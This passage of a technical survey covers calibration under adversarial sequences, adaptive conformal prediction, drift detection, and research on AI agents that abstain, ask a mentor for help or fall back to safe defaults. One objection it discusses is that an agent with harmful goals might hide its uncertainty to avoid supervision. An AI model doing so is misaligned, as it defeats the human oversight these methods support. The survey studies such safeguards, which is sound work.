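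No prior can avoid this problem. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) showed how to construct, for any given prior, a weather sequence on which its forecasts are miscalibrated. The probability of rain always differs from the forecast. For example, it is 80% after a forecast of 30% and 10% after a forecast of 90%. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, use a simpler sequence, in which it rains on every day when the forecast is below 50% and on no others. Any deterministic forecaster is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points at every forecast value.

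### How random forecasts stay calibrated

An adversary must know each forecast in advance to construct such a sequence. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can get arbitrarily close to calibration on every sequence. The result holds even if the adversary knows the method and the whole history, as long as the adversary doesn't know the next random draw.

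Foster and Hart give a short version of the proof. The forecaster uses only the values $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$. For each value $x$, let $G(x)$ be the number of rainy days that followed this forecast, minus the number there should have been. If the forecaster has said 30% on 50 days and it rained on 19 of them, $G(0.3) = 19 - 15 = 4$. The forecaster tries to limit the sum of the squares of all these excesses. If today's forecast is $c$ and the outcome is $a$ (1 for rain, 0 for none), the sum changes by

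$$(G(c) + a - c)^2 - G(c)^2 = 2\,G(c)\,(a - c) + (a-c)^2.$$

The last term is at most 1 per day, which is negligible in the long run. The forecaster controls the other term as follows:

1. If some value has $G(x) = 0$, forecast it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighboring values $c_1 < c_2$ with $G(c_1) > 0 > G(c_2)$. Such a pair must exist, because $G(0)$ cannot be negative and $G(1)$ cannot be positive.
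3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make $p_1 G(c_1) + p_2 G(c_2) = 0$.

If $G(0.3) = 4$ and $G(0.4) = -2$, the forecaster says 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. The table shows $G(c)(a-c)$ for each case:

| Outcome | Forecast 30% | Forecast 40% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0.13 |
| No rain | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

The average is small whatever the weather does, and it shrinks as the neighboring values get closer together. A slight variant of the procedure reduces the long-run calibration error to $1/(2N)$, or 5 percentage points for forecasts in steps of 10 points. *Statistical calibration* (Carvajal, 2009) presents a version whose average is exactly zero, because it measures both neighbors' errors from the boundary between them.

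The procedure only makes new errors tend to offset old ones, without predicting anything about tomorrow. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting". The procedure's forecasts can therefore be calibrated but uninformative, like those of the forecaster at the clinic who gave every patient a 10% chance of disease.

### When outcomes respond to the forecast

Spammers who can test a message on the filter before sending it see the forecast before they choose the outcome. Randomizing the forecast doesn't help against them, because they see which forecast was drawn.

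Foster and Hart relax the definition of calibration. Ordinary calibration evaluates forecasts of 69.9% and 70% separately, while continuous calibration pools nearby forecasts, using weights that change gradually with the forecast. A deterministic forecaster can achieve continuous calibration on every sequence, even if the outcomes depend on the announced forecasts. In the example where it rains only after forecasts below 50%, the forecaster could alternate between 49% and 51%. It would rain after every 49% forecast and never after a 51% forecast, but when the two are pooled, rain follows half of the forecasts near 50%.

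With these forecasts, a person who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% would still carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. Foster and Hart point out that a decision maker near the threshold is almost indifferent between the two actions, so choosing at random does little harm. Someone whose chance of taking the umbrella rises gradually as the forecast passes 50% would be right about half the time.

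### How long calibration takes

These guarantees hold in the long run, and researchers are still working out how many forecasts that takes. Let the total calibration error after $T$ forecasts be the sum of $|G(x)|$ over all forecast values. The classical bound on this total grows like $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constant factors, this bounds the average error at 10 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1 point after a million.

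For more than two decades, nobody improved the exponent of 2/3. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) reports that a 2025 proof lowered it by an unspecified amount and showed that no method can do better than $T^{0.54389}$. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) examines how far below 2/3 the exponent can go.

For smooth calibration, which also pools nearby forecasts, the lowest total error that can be guaranteed is now known to be of order $\sqrt{T}$. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that an adversary can force an error of this order, and existing methods already keep the error to it. Ignoring constants again, the average error is about 3 points after 1,000 forecasts and 0.1 points after a million. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*,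 avoid random forecasts instead by letting the forecaster state an interval of probabilities.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction has its own method for arbitrary sequences. Split conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from past errors, and its coverage can fail when those errors no longer represent new ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the width after every outcome. At step $t$, the interval includes every value whose error would be at most the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of recent errors. With a target miss rate $\alpha$ and a step size $\gamma$, the update is

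$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore undo one miss, so $\alpha_t$ holds steady only if one interval in ten misses.

The proof of the long-run guarantee is short. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

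$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

The left side cannot become large. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the interval includes every possible value, so it cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ rises above 1, the interval is empty, so it must miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. Dividing by $\gamma T$ then bounds the distance between the actual miss rate and the target:

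$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the bound is $181/T$. After 1,000 steps it is 0.181, so the miss rate could be from 0% to 28.1%. After 10,000 steps it is 0.0181, so the miss rate must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. The bound holds for every sequence, including one an adversary chooses after seeing the intervals.

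A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the intervals erratic. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.019, but three misses in a row are enough to take $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to below zero and make the next interval infinite. In theory, the step size should be larger when the world changes faster, but a developer rarely knows the rate of change.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, with a target coverage of 90%. They refitted a standard financial model on the previous 1,250 trading days and measured coverage over two-year windows. With a fixed $\alpha_t$, coverage strayed far from 90% for four stocks and collapsed for one of them, Fannie Mae, during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, it varied no more than chance would explain. They picked these four from 12 because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method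 did well on all 12. It depended on a good measure of error, though, and coverage varied much more when they stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility.

The second test was to predict Joe Biden's 2020 vote in about 3,000 US counties. The researchers revealed the results one time zone at a time. Coverage with a fixed $\alpha_t$ dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%.

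### What the long-run average hides

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, derive several versions of conformal prediction from a single framework. They describe the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference as weaker than the others because it applies only to average coverage over the stream. Standard conformal prediction, by contrast, gives the next interval a 90% chance of containing the true value when its assumptions are met.

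The misses can therefore cluster just after a change. Suppose $\alpha_t$ has to fall from 0.1 to 0.02 after a change to restore 90% coverage. With $\gamma = 0.005$, this takes 0.08/0.005 = 16 more misses than the target allows. In the worst case, the method can miss 23 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, and a robot could depend on those particular predictions.

Useless intervals can also satisfy the guarantee. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that a method would have 90% coverage on any data if it included every possible value 90% of the time and no values the other 10%.

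To rule this out, researchers also measure the quantile loss. If $S$ is the smallest half-width that would have covered the truth and $\hat s$ is the one the method chose, the loss is

$$\max\{(1-\alpha)(S - \hat s),\; \alpha(\hat s - S)\}.$$

For a 10% miss rate, the loss is 0.9 per unit of missing width and 0.1 per unit of excess width. Suppose the required half-width is always 10 and the largest possible is 100. The useless method then has a loss of 9 at every step, from 0.1 × 90 when it includes everything and 0.9 × 10 when it includes nothing. A constant half-width of 10 has no loss. Regret is a method's total loss minus that of the best constant width, so a method with low regret cannot rely on switching between these extremes.

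### Giving recent data more weight

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) restore a guarantee for the next prediction by assuming that recent data resemble the next data point. They weight an error from $k$ steps ago by $\rho^k$, where $\rho$ is slightly below 1. Unlike the weights for covariate shift, these don't require a density ratio, and they allow $p(y \mid x)$ to change too.

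The guarantee depends on how quickly the data change. If the examples are independent and the distribution moves by at most $\epsilon$ per step in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability two distributions give to any event), coverage falls short of the target by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\rho)$. For $\rho = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, that is 2 percentage points. If the distribution instead changed abruptly $k$ steps ago and has been stable since, the shortfall is at most $\rho^k$. With the same $\rho$, that is 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300. A smaller $\rho$ reduces the weight of old data faster but also reduces the effective sample size, which at $\rho = 0.99$ is about 200 however long the history.

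Barber and colleagues compared three methods on simulated data with two abrupt changes, simulated data with gradual drift, and Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999. The target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Abrupt changes: coverage | Width | Drift: coverage | Width | Electricity: coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.5% | 5.99 | 83.8% | 3.73 | 85.2% | 0.565 |
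| More weight on recent errors | 88.4% | 6.83 | 88.8% | 4.29 | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Same, with the model also fitted mainly to recent data | 90.6% | 4.13 | 90.7% | 3.45 | 89.3% | 0.527 |

Weighting the errors restored most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Also fitting the model to recent data improved its predictions, which made the intervals narrower than the original ones. Shuffling the electricity records brought coverage with equal weights to 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time.

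### Adapting at several speeds

Another approach runs adaptive conformal inference with several step sizes instead of one. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run eight copies in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. They average the copies' values of $\alpha_t$, giving more weight to copies with low recent quantile loss.

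The emphasis on recent loss mattered in a simulation where jumps went from small to large and back. An earlier method, AgACI, also combined several step sizes but evaluated them on their whole history. It was slow to increase its step size when the large jumps began and never reduced it after they ended. The new method adjusted both times. On data that never changed, it was slightly worse than AgACI because it could not settle on a single step size.

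Bhatnagar and colleagues aim for low regret over every stretch of time, a property known as strong adaptivity. Their method, SAOCP, starts a new copy of a simple width-adjusting algorithm at every step and gives each a limited lifetime. The lifetime is proportional to the largest power of 2 that divides the starting step, so a copy that starts at step 96 runs 32 times as long as one that starts at step 97. At any time, some copies use only recent data and can take over soon after a change.

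They tested it on 4,227 daily time series from a forecasting competition, again with a 90% target. The table shows overall coverage and the average error in the worst 20-step window, in percentage points. FACI is an early version of Gibbs and Candès's eight-copy method.

| Method | Boosted trees: coverage | Worst window | Prophet model: coverage | Worst window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 76.9% | 47 | 59.9% | 61 |
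| FACI | 84.6% | 31 | 76.7% | 40 |
| FACI, setting the width directly | 87.5% | 24 | 86.6% | 21 |
| SAOCP | 86.9% | 21 | 86.7% | 17 |

Most of SAOCP's advantage over FACI came from setting the interval width directly. The original FACI takes its width from a quantile of past errors, so no finite interval can be wider than the largest of them. Giving each expert a limited lifetime helped less. Part of the remaining error is due to chance, since a method with exactly a 10% chance of missing at each step would still miss at least five times in about 4% of 20-step windows.

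The researchers also switched a stream of photographs between clean and heavily corrupted versions every 500 images. SAOCP and the simple algorithm it builds on stayed closest to 90% coverage, especially right after each switch.

### Detecting drift

Adaptive methods adjust to changes in the world without alerting anyone, whereas a drift detector raises an alarm so that people can investigate, retrain the model or discard old data.

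One kind of detector tracks the error rate. Suppose a model normally makes errors 10% of the time, and its developer wants to detect a rise to 30%. The detector keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after each error, and multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9 after each correct prediction. While the error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, as in a fair bet, so the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. At an error rate of 30%, the score typically grows by about 17% per prediction and reaches 100 after about 30 predictions.

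During a long quiet period, however, the score usually shrinks toward zero, and it could take hundreds of steps to recover. The CUSUM test solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls lower. The resets make false alarms inevitable, but with an alarm threshold of $A$, they are on average at least $A$ steps apart.

| Alarm threshold | Minimum average gap between false alarms | Delay if errors rise to 30% | Delay if errors rise to 15% |
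|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 steps | about 30 steps | about 380 steps |
| 1,000 | 1,000 steps | about 45 steps | about 560 steps |
| 10,000 | 10,000 steps | about 60 steps | about 750 steps |

Each delay assumes multipliers suited to that rise in the error rate. Making false alarms 100 times rarer only doubles the delay, but a small rise takes over 12 times as long to detect as a large one. This kind of detector also misses changes that leave the error rate the same, even if every stated probability becomes wrong.

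A more general detector tests whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely. If they are, the newest example's score is equally likely to have any rank, as in split conformal prediction. The detector calculates the winnings from a hypothetical bet against this, which grow if recent scores keep ranking unusually high or low. Barber and colleagues note that such tests can form the basis of changepoint detection, and that an earlier analysis found drift in the electricity data. If the score measures only how unusual an input is, the test needs no labels, but like a batch test, it cannot show whether the model's accuracy has fallen.

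The harm from a false alarm or a missed change depends on what the developer does after an alarm. If the developer refits the model using only the data since the last detected change, a false alarm discards useful examples, and a missed change leaves misleading ones in the training set.

### Late and missing labels

Most of these methods need to know whether each prediction was right. Gibbs and Candès listed late labels as an open problem in their 2021 paper. If every label arrives $d$ steps late, the argument for their long-run bound still works, but the bound after $T$ steps grows by up to about $2d/T$. A delay of 100 steps could add 20 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 2 points after 10,000. The forecasting tests by Bhatnagar and colleagues included a mild delay, since the methods had to predict 24 to 30 steps ahead before learning any of the outcomes.

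An agent's own actions can also prevent labels from arriving. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a filter that deletes messages gets no complaints about the legitimate ones it deleted. The filter's measured error rate covers only the messages it let through, so it could block more and more legitimate mail without setting off any detector. Sending a random 1% of blocked messages to a reviewer, and counting each result 100 times, would correct the estimate on average, but the estimate would be noisy. If 10,000 blocked messages included 200 legitimate ones, the reviewer would find two of them on average, and none about 13% of the time.

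## Acting on uncertainty: abstaining, asking for help and falling back

A drift alarm or a low probability helps only if the agent has a better option than carrying on as usual. It might decline the task, ask a person, gather more information, experiment on a small scale or switch to a safe default. Each of these options works only under certain conditions.

### Responses to a warning

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and later finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, because the training data fit all three possibilities. The robot has several options:

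| Response | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Leave the coffee unmade | Inaction that does little harm |
| Ask | Ask the owner about the vase | A person who knows the answer and replies in time |
| Gather information | Check whether the vase holds flowers | An observation that separates the possibilities |
| Experiment at low stakes | Nudge the vase slightly | A small, reversible step that predicts the effect of a larger one |
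| Fall back | Move the arm away and hold still | A default that is safe in this situation too |

Plaut argues for caution by pointing to weaknesses in three alternatives. More comprehensive training cannot cover every situation, partly because the world keeps changing. An agent that generalizes better still would not know what to do about the vase, because the answer is not in the data. Constant human supervision takes too many people and may be too slow, while an AI supervisor could itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. Plaut therefore proposes that agents detect unfamiliar situations themselves, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives.

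### Noticing that the data are ambiguous

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the detection problem "inductive ambiguity identification", a name taken from a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. A system should recognize when its training data don't determine the right answer, and ask the user only then.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story they call a parable. The US Army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network has learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues also repeat an anecdote from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that told types of bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in their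 microscope slides. The bubbles differed because the laboratory had made the slides on different days.

A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud. One approach is active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label. It keeps several plausible hypotheses and requests labels that will rule some of them out. Here, one labeled photograph of an American tank in sunshine would show whether the correct label depends on tank type or brightness.

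A Bayesian classifier could also give a less confident prediction for that photograph, but only if its designers had included a variable for the effect of brightness. Choosing the right variables in advance is difficult.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, developed a learning framework, KWIK, for settings where the learner's own actions affect which examples it sees. In its simplest form, each hypothesis gives one definite answer for every input, and the learner proceeds as follows:

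1. List all the hypotheses that fit the data so far.
2. For a new input, compare their answers.
3. If they all agree, give that answer.
4. If they disagree, say "I don't know", learn the correct label, and delete every hypothesis that got it wrong.

Suppose there are $N$ hypotheses and one of them is true. The true hypothesis always stays on the list, so any answer that all the remaining hypotheses share must be right. Each time the learner says "I don't know", it then deletes at least one of the $N-1$ false hypotheses, so it asks at most $N-1$ times and never makes an error. This holds for any sequence of inputs, even if their distribution shifts.

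*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as a special case in which an error incurs an infinite loss and abstaining incurs a finite one. In the earlier act-or-ask calculation, an infinite loss for errors would raise the threshold for acting to 100%.

Avoiding every error can take a huge number of questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a worst case in which the learner needs $2^n - 1$ examples before it can be sure. For example, if a machine has 20 switches and exactly one combination of settings is dangerous, any combination the learner has not seen might be the dangerous one, so it could have to ask 1,048,575 questions. A learner that answered "safe" until it met the dangerous combination would ask no questions and make only one error. Which approach is better depends on how much harm that error would cause.

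KWIK's guarantee also fails if none of the hypotheses is true. If the user's labels depend on something other than tank type or brightness, both hypotheses can predict the same wrong answer, and the learner will give it without asking. Concept drift causes a similar problem, because the learner may already have deleted the hypothesis that has become true.

Szita and Szepesvári relaxed this requirement by assuming only that some hypothesis is within a known distance of the truth, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels needed may then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. For cases where the truth is on the list, they knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple problems, such as those with small finite sets of hypotheses or linear hypotheses with few dimensions. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021)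 objects that KWIK treats abstention as temporary, whereas in some applications it makes sense to abstain indefinitely.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

A KWIK learner only labels inputs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply a similar kind of caution to an agent whose actions change the world. The agent starts with a set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from its actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it keeps the most probable models until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total probability. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of those models:

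$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in world-model $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here is an example with four models:

| World-model | Probability | Value of a new action | Value of a familiar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 6% | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 4% | 0 | 0.5 |

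The new action has the higher average value, at 0.78. With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent considers only A and B, so it takes the new action. With $\beta = 0.95$, it also considers C, in which the new action is worthless, so it takes the familiar one.

Because a pessimistic agent avoids experiments, it learns from a mentor, which could be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, then calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

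Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of an imaginary variant of that world, divided by $w(\mu)$.

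The variant is identical to the true world until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. No observation before $E$ can distinguish the two worlds, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the variant remains among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either chooses another action or defers. The designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it, but checking whether it has happened must not take too much computation.

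The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, which would raise the probability the agent assigns to the true world before it takes over.

As in KWIK, the set of models must include the true one. If the set is large enough to make this a mild assumption, the calculations are intractable. The theorem's protection applies to every unprecedented event of the right complexity, including good ones. The agent can still improve on its mentor using familiar actions. If the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and one gives twice the reward of the other, the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

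### Asking before an irreparable mistake

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses distances between situations instead of Bayesian beliefs. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action that the mentor's fixed policy prescribes. The agent never observes its payoff, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs.

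Small risks add up quickly under this rule. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, and only a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000. Standard online learning asks only that the average loss per round approach zero, which allows any number of disasters if they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues instead require the expected total regret over $T$ rounds to approach zero as $T$ grows:

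$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the payoff function, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy and $y_t$ the agent's action. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero.

Their main assumption, local generalization, is that advice about one input is nearly as good for a similar one. For some constant $L$ and any inputs $x$ and $x'$,

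$$\bigl|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

Suppose $x$ is the size of a spot on an X-ray and $L$ is 0.02 per millimeter. Then treating a 3.1 mm spot as the mentor would treat a 3 mm one adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. If danger jumps above 3 mm, size alone is the wrong measure of similarity, though a different encoding of the X-ray might satisfy the assumption.

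Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This excludes some simple policies, such as "operate if the spot is larger than some threshold", because an adversary can keep choosing sizes the learner is unsure about. The second condition, which allows such thresholds, is that the class has a finite VC dimension (the size of the largest set of inputs it can label in every possible way) and that the adversary cannot concentrate inputs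 too heavily in one place. Under either condition, their algorithm's total regret and its rate of asking both approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change their environment. Plaut illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent can't learn which is which by trial and error without risking a reward of 0 forever. The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method but asks for help in unfamiliar states. Its total regret and the number of times it asks for help both grow more slowly than the number of time steps.

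This allows the total regret to keep growing but protects against permanent traps. An agent that fell into one early would lose reward at every later step, so the average loss can approach zero only if falling into a trap becomes very unlikely. However, the algorithm must measure the similarity between states perfectly, and novelty detectors fall far short of this if their features leave out the relevant difference.

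Liaw and Plaut (2026) removed the mentor, so at each step their agent either follows its trained policy or abstains. Abstaining earns zero and reveals nothing about what acting would have earned. They assume that the policy earns a positive reward on fully familiar inputs and that rewards change gradually with distance from them. If the reward is 1 on a fully familiar input and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, it is at least −0.5 at a distance of 3. The agent can therefore try acting on moderately unfamiliar inputs with limited losses, and it always abstains on very unfamiliar ones. Its average regret approaches zero provided that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the result does not cover a world that keeps changing after deployment.

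### Objections to relying on help

An agent that asks for help too often is useless. If each agent makes 100 decisions an hour and asks for help with 2% of them, and each request takes two minutes to answer, one person could supervise 15 agents. If a change in the world then made every agent ask for help with half its decisions, answering an hour's requests would take 25 hours. Plaut responds that nobody should deploy high-stakes agents that people cannot at least partly supervise. That principle leaves open how to staff for a sudden surge in requests, when the agents need help most.

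Help may also come too late. A car at 50 km/h covers 139 meters during a ten-second wait. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) designed a learning algorithm that tries to avoid irreversible states and requests help if it enters one, as when a robot arm pushes an object off a table. Asking afterward works if a person can put the object back, but not if a car has already hit a pedestrian.

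Plaut recommends that an agent do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives, but either default may be unsafe. A car that stops whenever it is unsure could stop on a railway crossing. The belief that a default is safe is itself a prediction, and it can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

Another objection is that an agent with harmful goals might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such agents after deployment. An agent unsure of its objective has a reason to ask about it, but this helps only if training produces that uncertainty.

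Plaut's experiments with asking for help had moderate success at best. The experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level.

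Ensembles and another established novelty-detection method did no better than having the agent ask for help at random at the start of a level. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it asked more often on levels that took a long time. Neither method necessarily detects that the goal is ambiguous, and the second would be dangerous if reaching the wrong goal did immediate harm.

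Declining worked better in ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks for language-model agents that use software tools. Plaut's group tested 12 models with and without an instruction to quit in specified risky situations. On scales from 0 to 3, the instruction raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The group did not test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so part of the gain may have come from the reminder to be careful.

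### A car that switches to safe planning

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, built a controller, SODA-MPC, that falls back without waiting for a person. They tested it in simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The controller repeatedly plans a short path, follows the first part and plans again:

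1. Ten small neural networks, trained on recordings of real pedestrians, predict where the pedestrian will go.
2. A monitor measures how widely the predictions spread in the direction where they disagree most.
3. If the spread is below a threshold, the car plans around the average prediction.
4. If the spread is above the threshold, the car ignores the predictions and avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

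If the maximum speed is 3 meters per second, the area to avoid two seconds ahead is a circle with a radius of 6 meters.

The researchers used conformal prediction to set the threshold. They measured the spread on held-out examples of normal behavior, taking one moment from each trajectory because moments from the same trajectory are not independent. With 100 examples and a threshold at the 97th smallest spread, a new normal example has a chance of about 1 − 97/101, or 4%, of triggering a false alarm. The guarantee does not cover how often the monitor detects abnormal behavior, which depends on whether the networks disagree about that behavior.

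In the hardest test, the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car. SODA-MPC avoided every collision, while a version that always trusted the predictions and an earlier method that added a safety margin calibrated on normal pedestrians each collided at least once. When the pedestrian crossed normally, SODA-MPC got past in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the version that always trusted the predictions. A version that always avoided the whole area the pedestrian could reach never collided but consistently failed to reach its goal.

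The monitor flagged 4.4% of normal behavior and 91.3% of abnormal behavior. With a larger prediction model, it flagged 13.9% of 6,230 normal trajectories and 91.7% of 230 abnormal ones. False alarms were more common in that test because a whole trajectory was flagged if any single moment was. At a 4% false alarm rate per moment, four independent moments would produce at least one false alarm about 15% of the time.

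If one pedestrian in 1,000 behaved abnormally, fewer than 1% of these alarms would be right. That may be acceptable, since a false alarm only makes the car drive more cautiously for a while. But in a crowd, the reachable areas could leave the car nowhere to go, and Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback may be too conservative in dense settings. The fallback would also be unsafe if someone on an electric scooter moved faster than the assumed maximum.

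### Certified abstention

A system that can decline to answer needs a threshold for when to do so. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's request. They trained a simple model to predict the risk of error from signals such as the top option's probability, its lead over the second option and the number of options. The system answers only if the predicted risk is low enough.

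To certify a threshold, they tested candidates from the strictest to the most permissive on separate labeled data. A candidate passed if a 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered inputs was below the target. Testing stopped at the first failure, and the system used the last threshold that had passed. With a 10% target and 100 answered inputs, a candidate with five errors would pass and one with six would fail.

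If later data come from the same distribution, the error rate will meet the target with at least 90% probability. No such guarantee is possible for shifts that the certification data do not represent. Saeed and colleagues therefore counted how often each method missed a 10% target on nine shifted datasets, with three training runs for each of two models:

| Method | Small model: targets missed | Inputs answered | Larger model: targets missed | Inputs answered |
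|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Conformal sets, answering if only one option remains | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |

The learned score was safer than the top probability, possibly because a given probability means something different with 4 options than with 77. Conformal sets did poorly because they control how often the set contains the right answer across all inputs, not the error rate among the inputs the system answers.

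The full system also chose among thresholds based on how far each input was from familiar data, but this made little difference. An earlier version that included the distance in the risk score missed more targets. Distance alone predicted errors barely better than chance, because some unfamiliar tasks were easy and some familiar-looking questions produced confident errors.

With a target error rate of 5%, the full system answered none of the shifted inputs with the small model and 1.4% of them with the larger one. Certifying such a low error rate takes many examples. If the system answers only 60 inputs at a candidate threshold, a single error makes that threshold fail. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, every possible answer was wrong, but the system abstained on only about 40% of these inputs.

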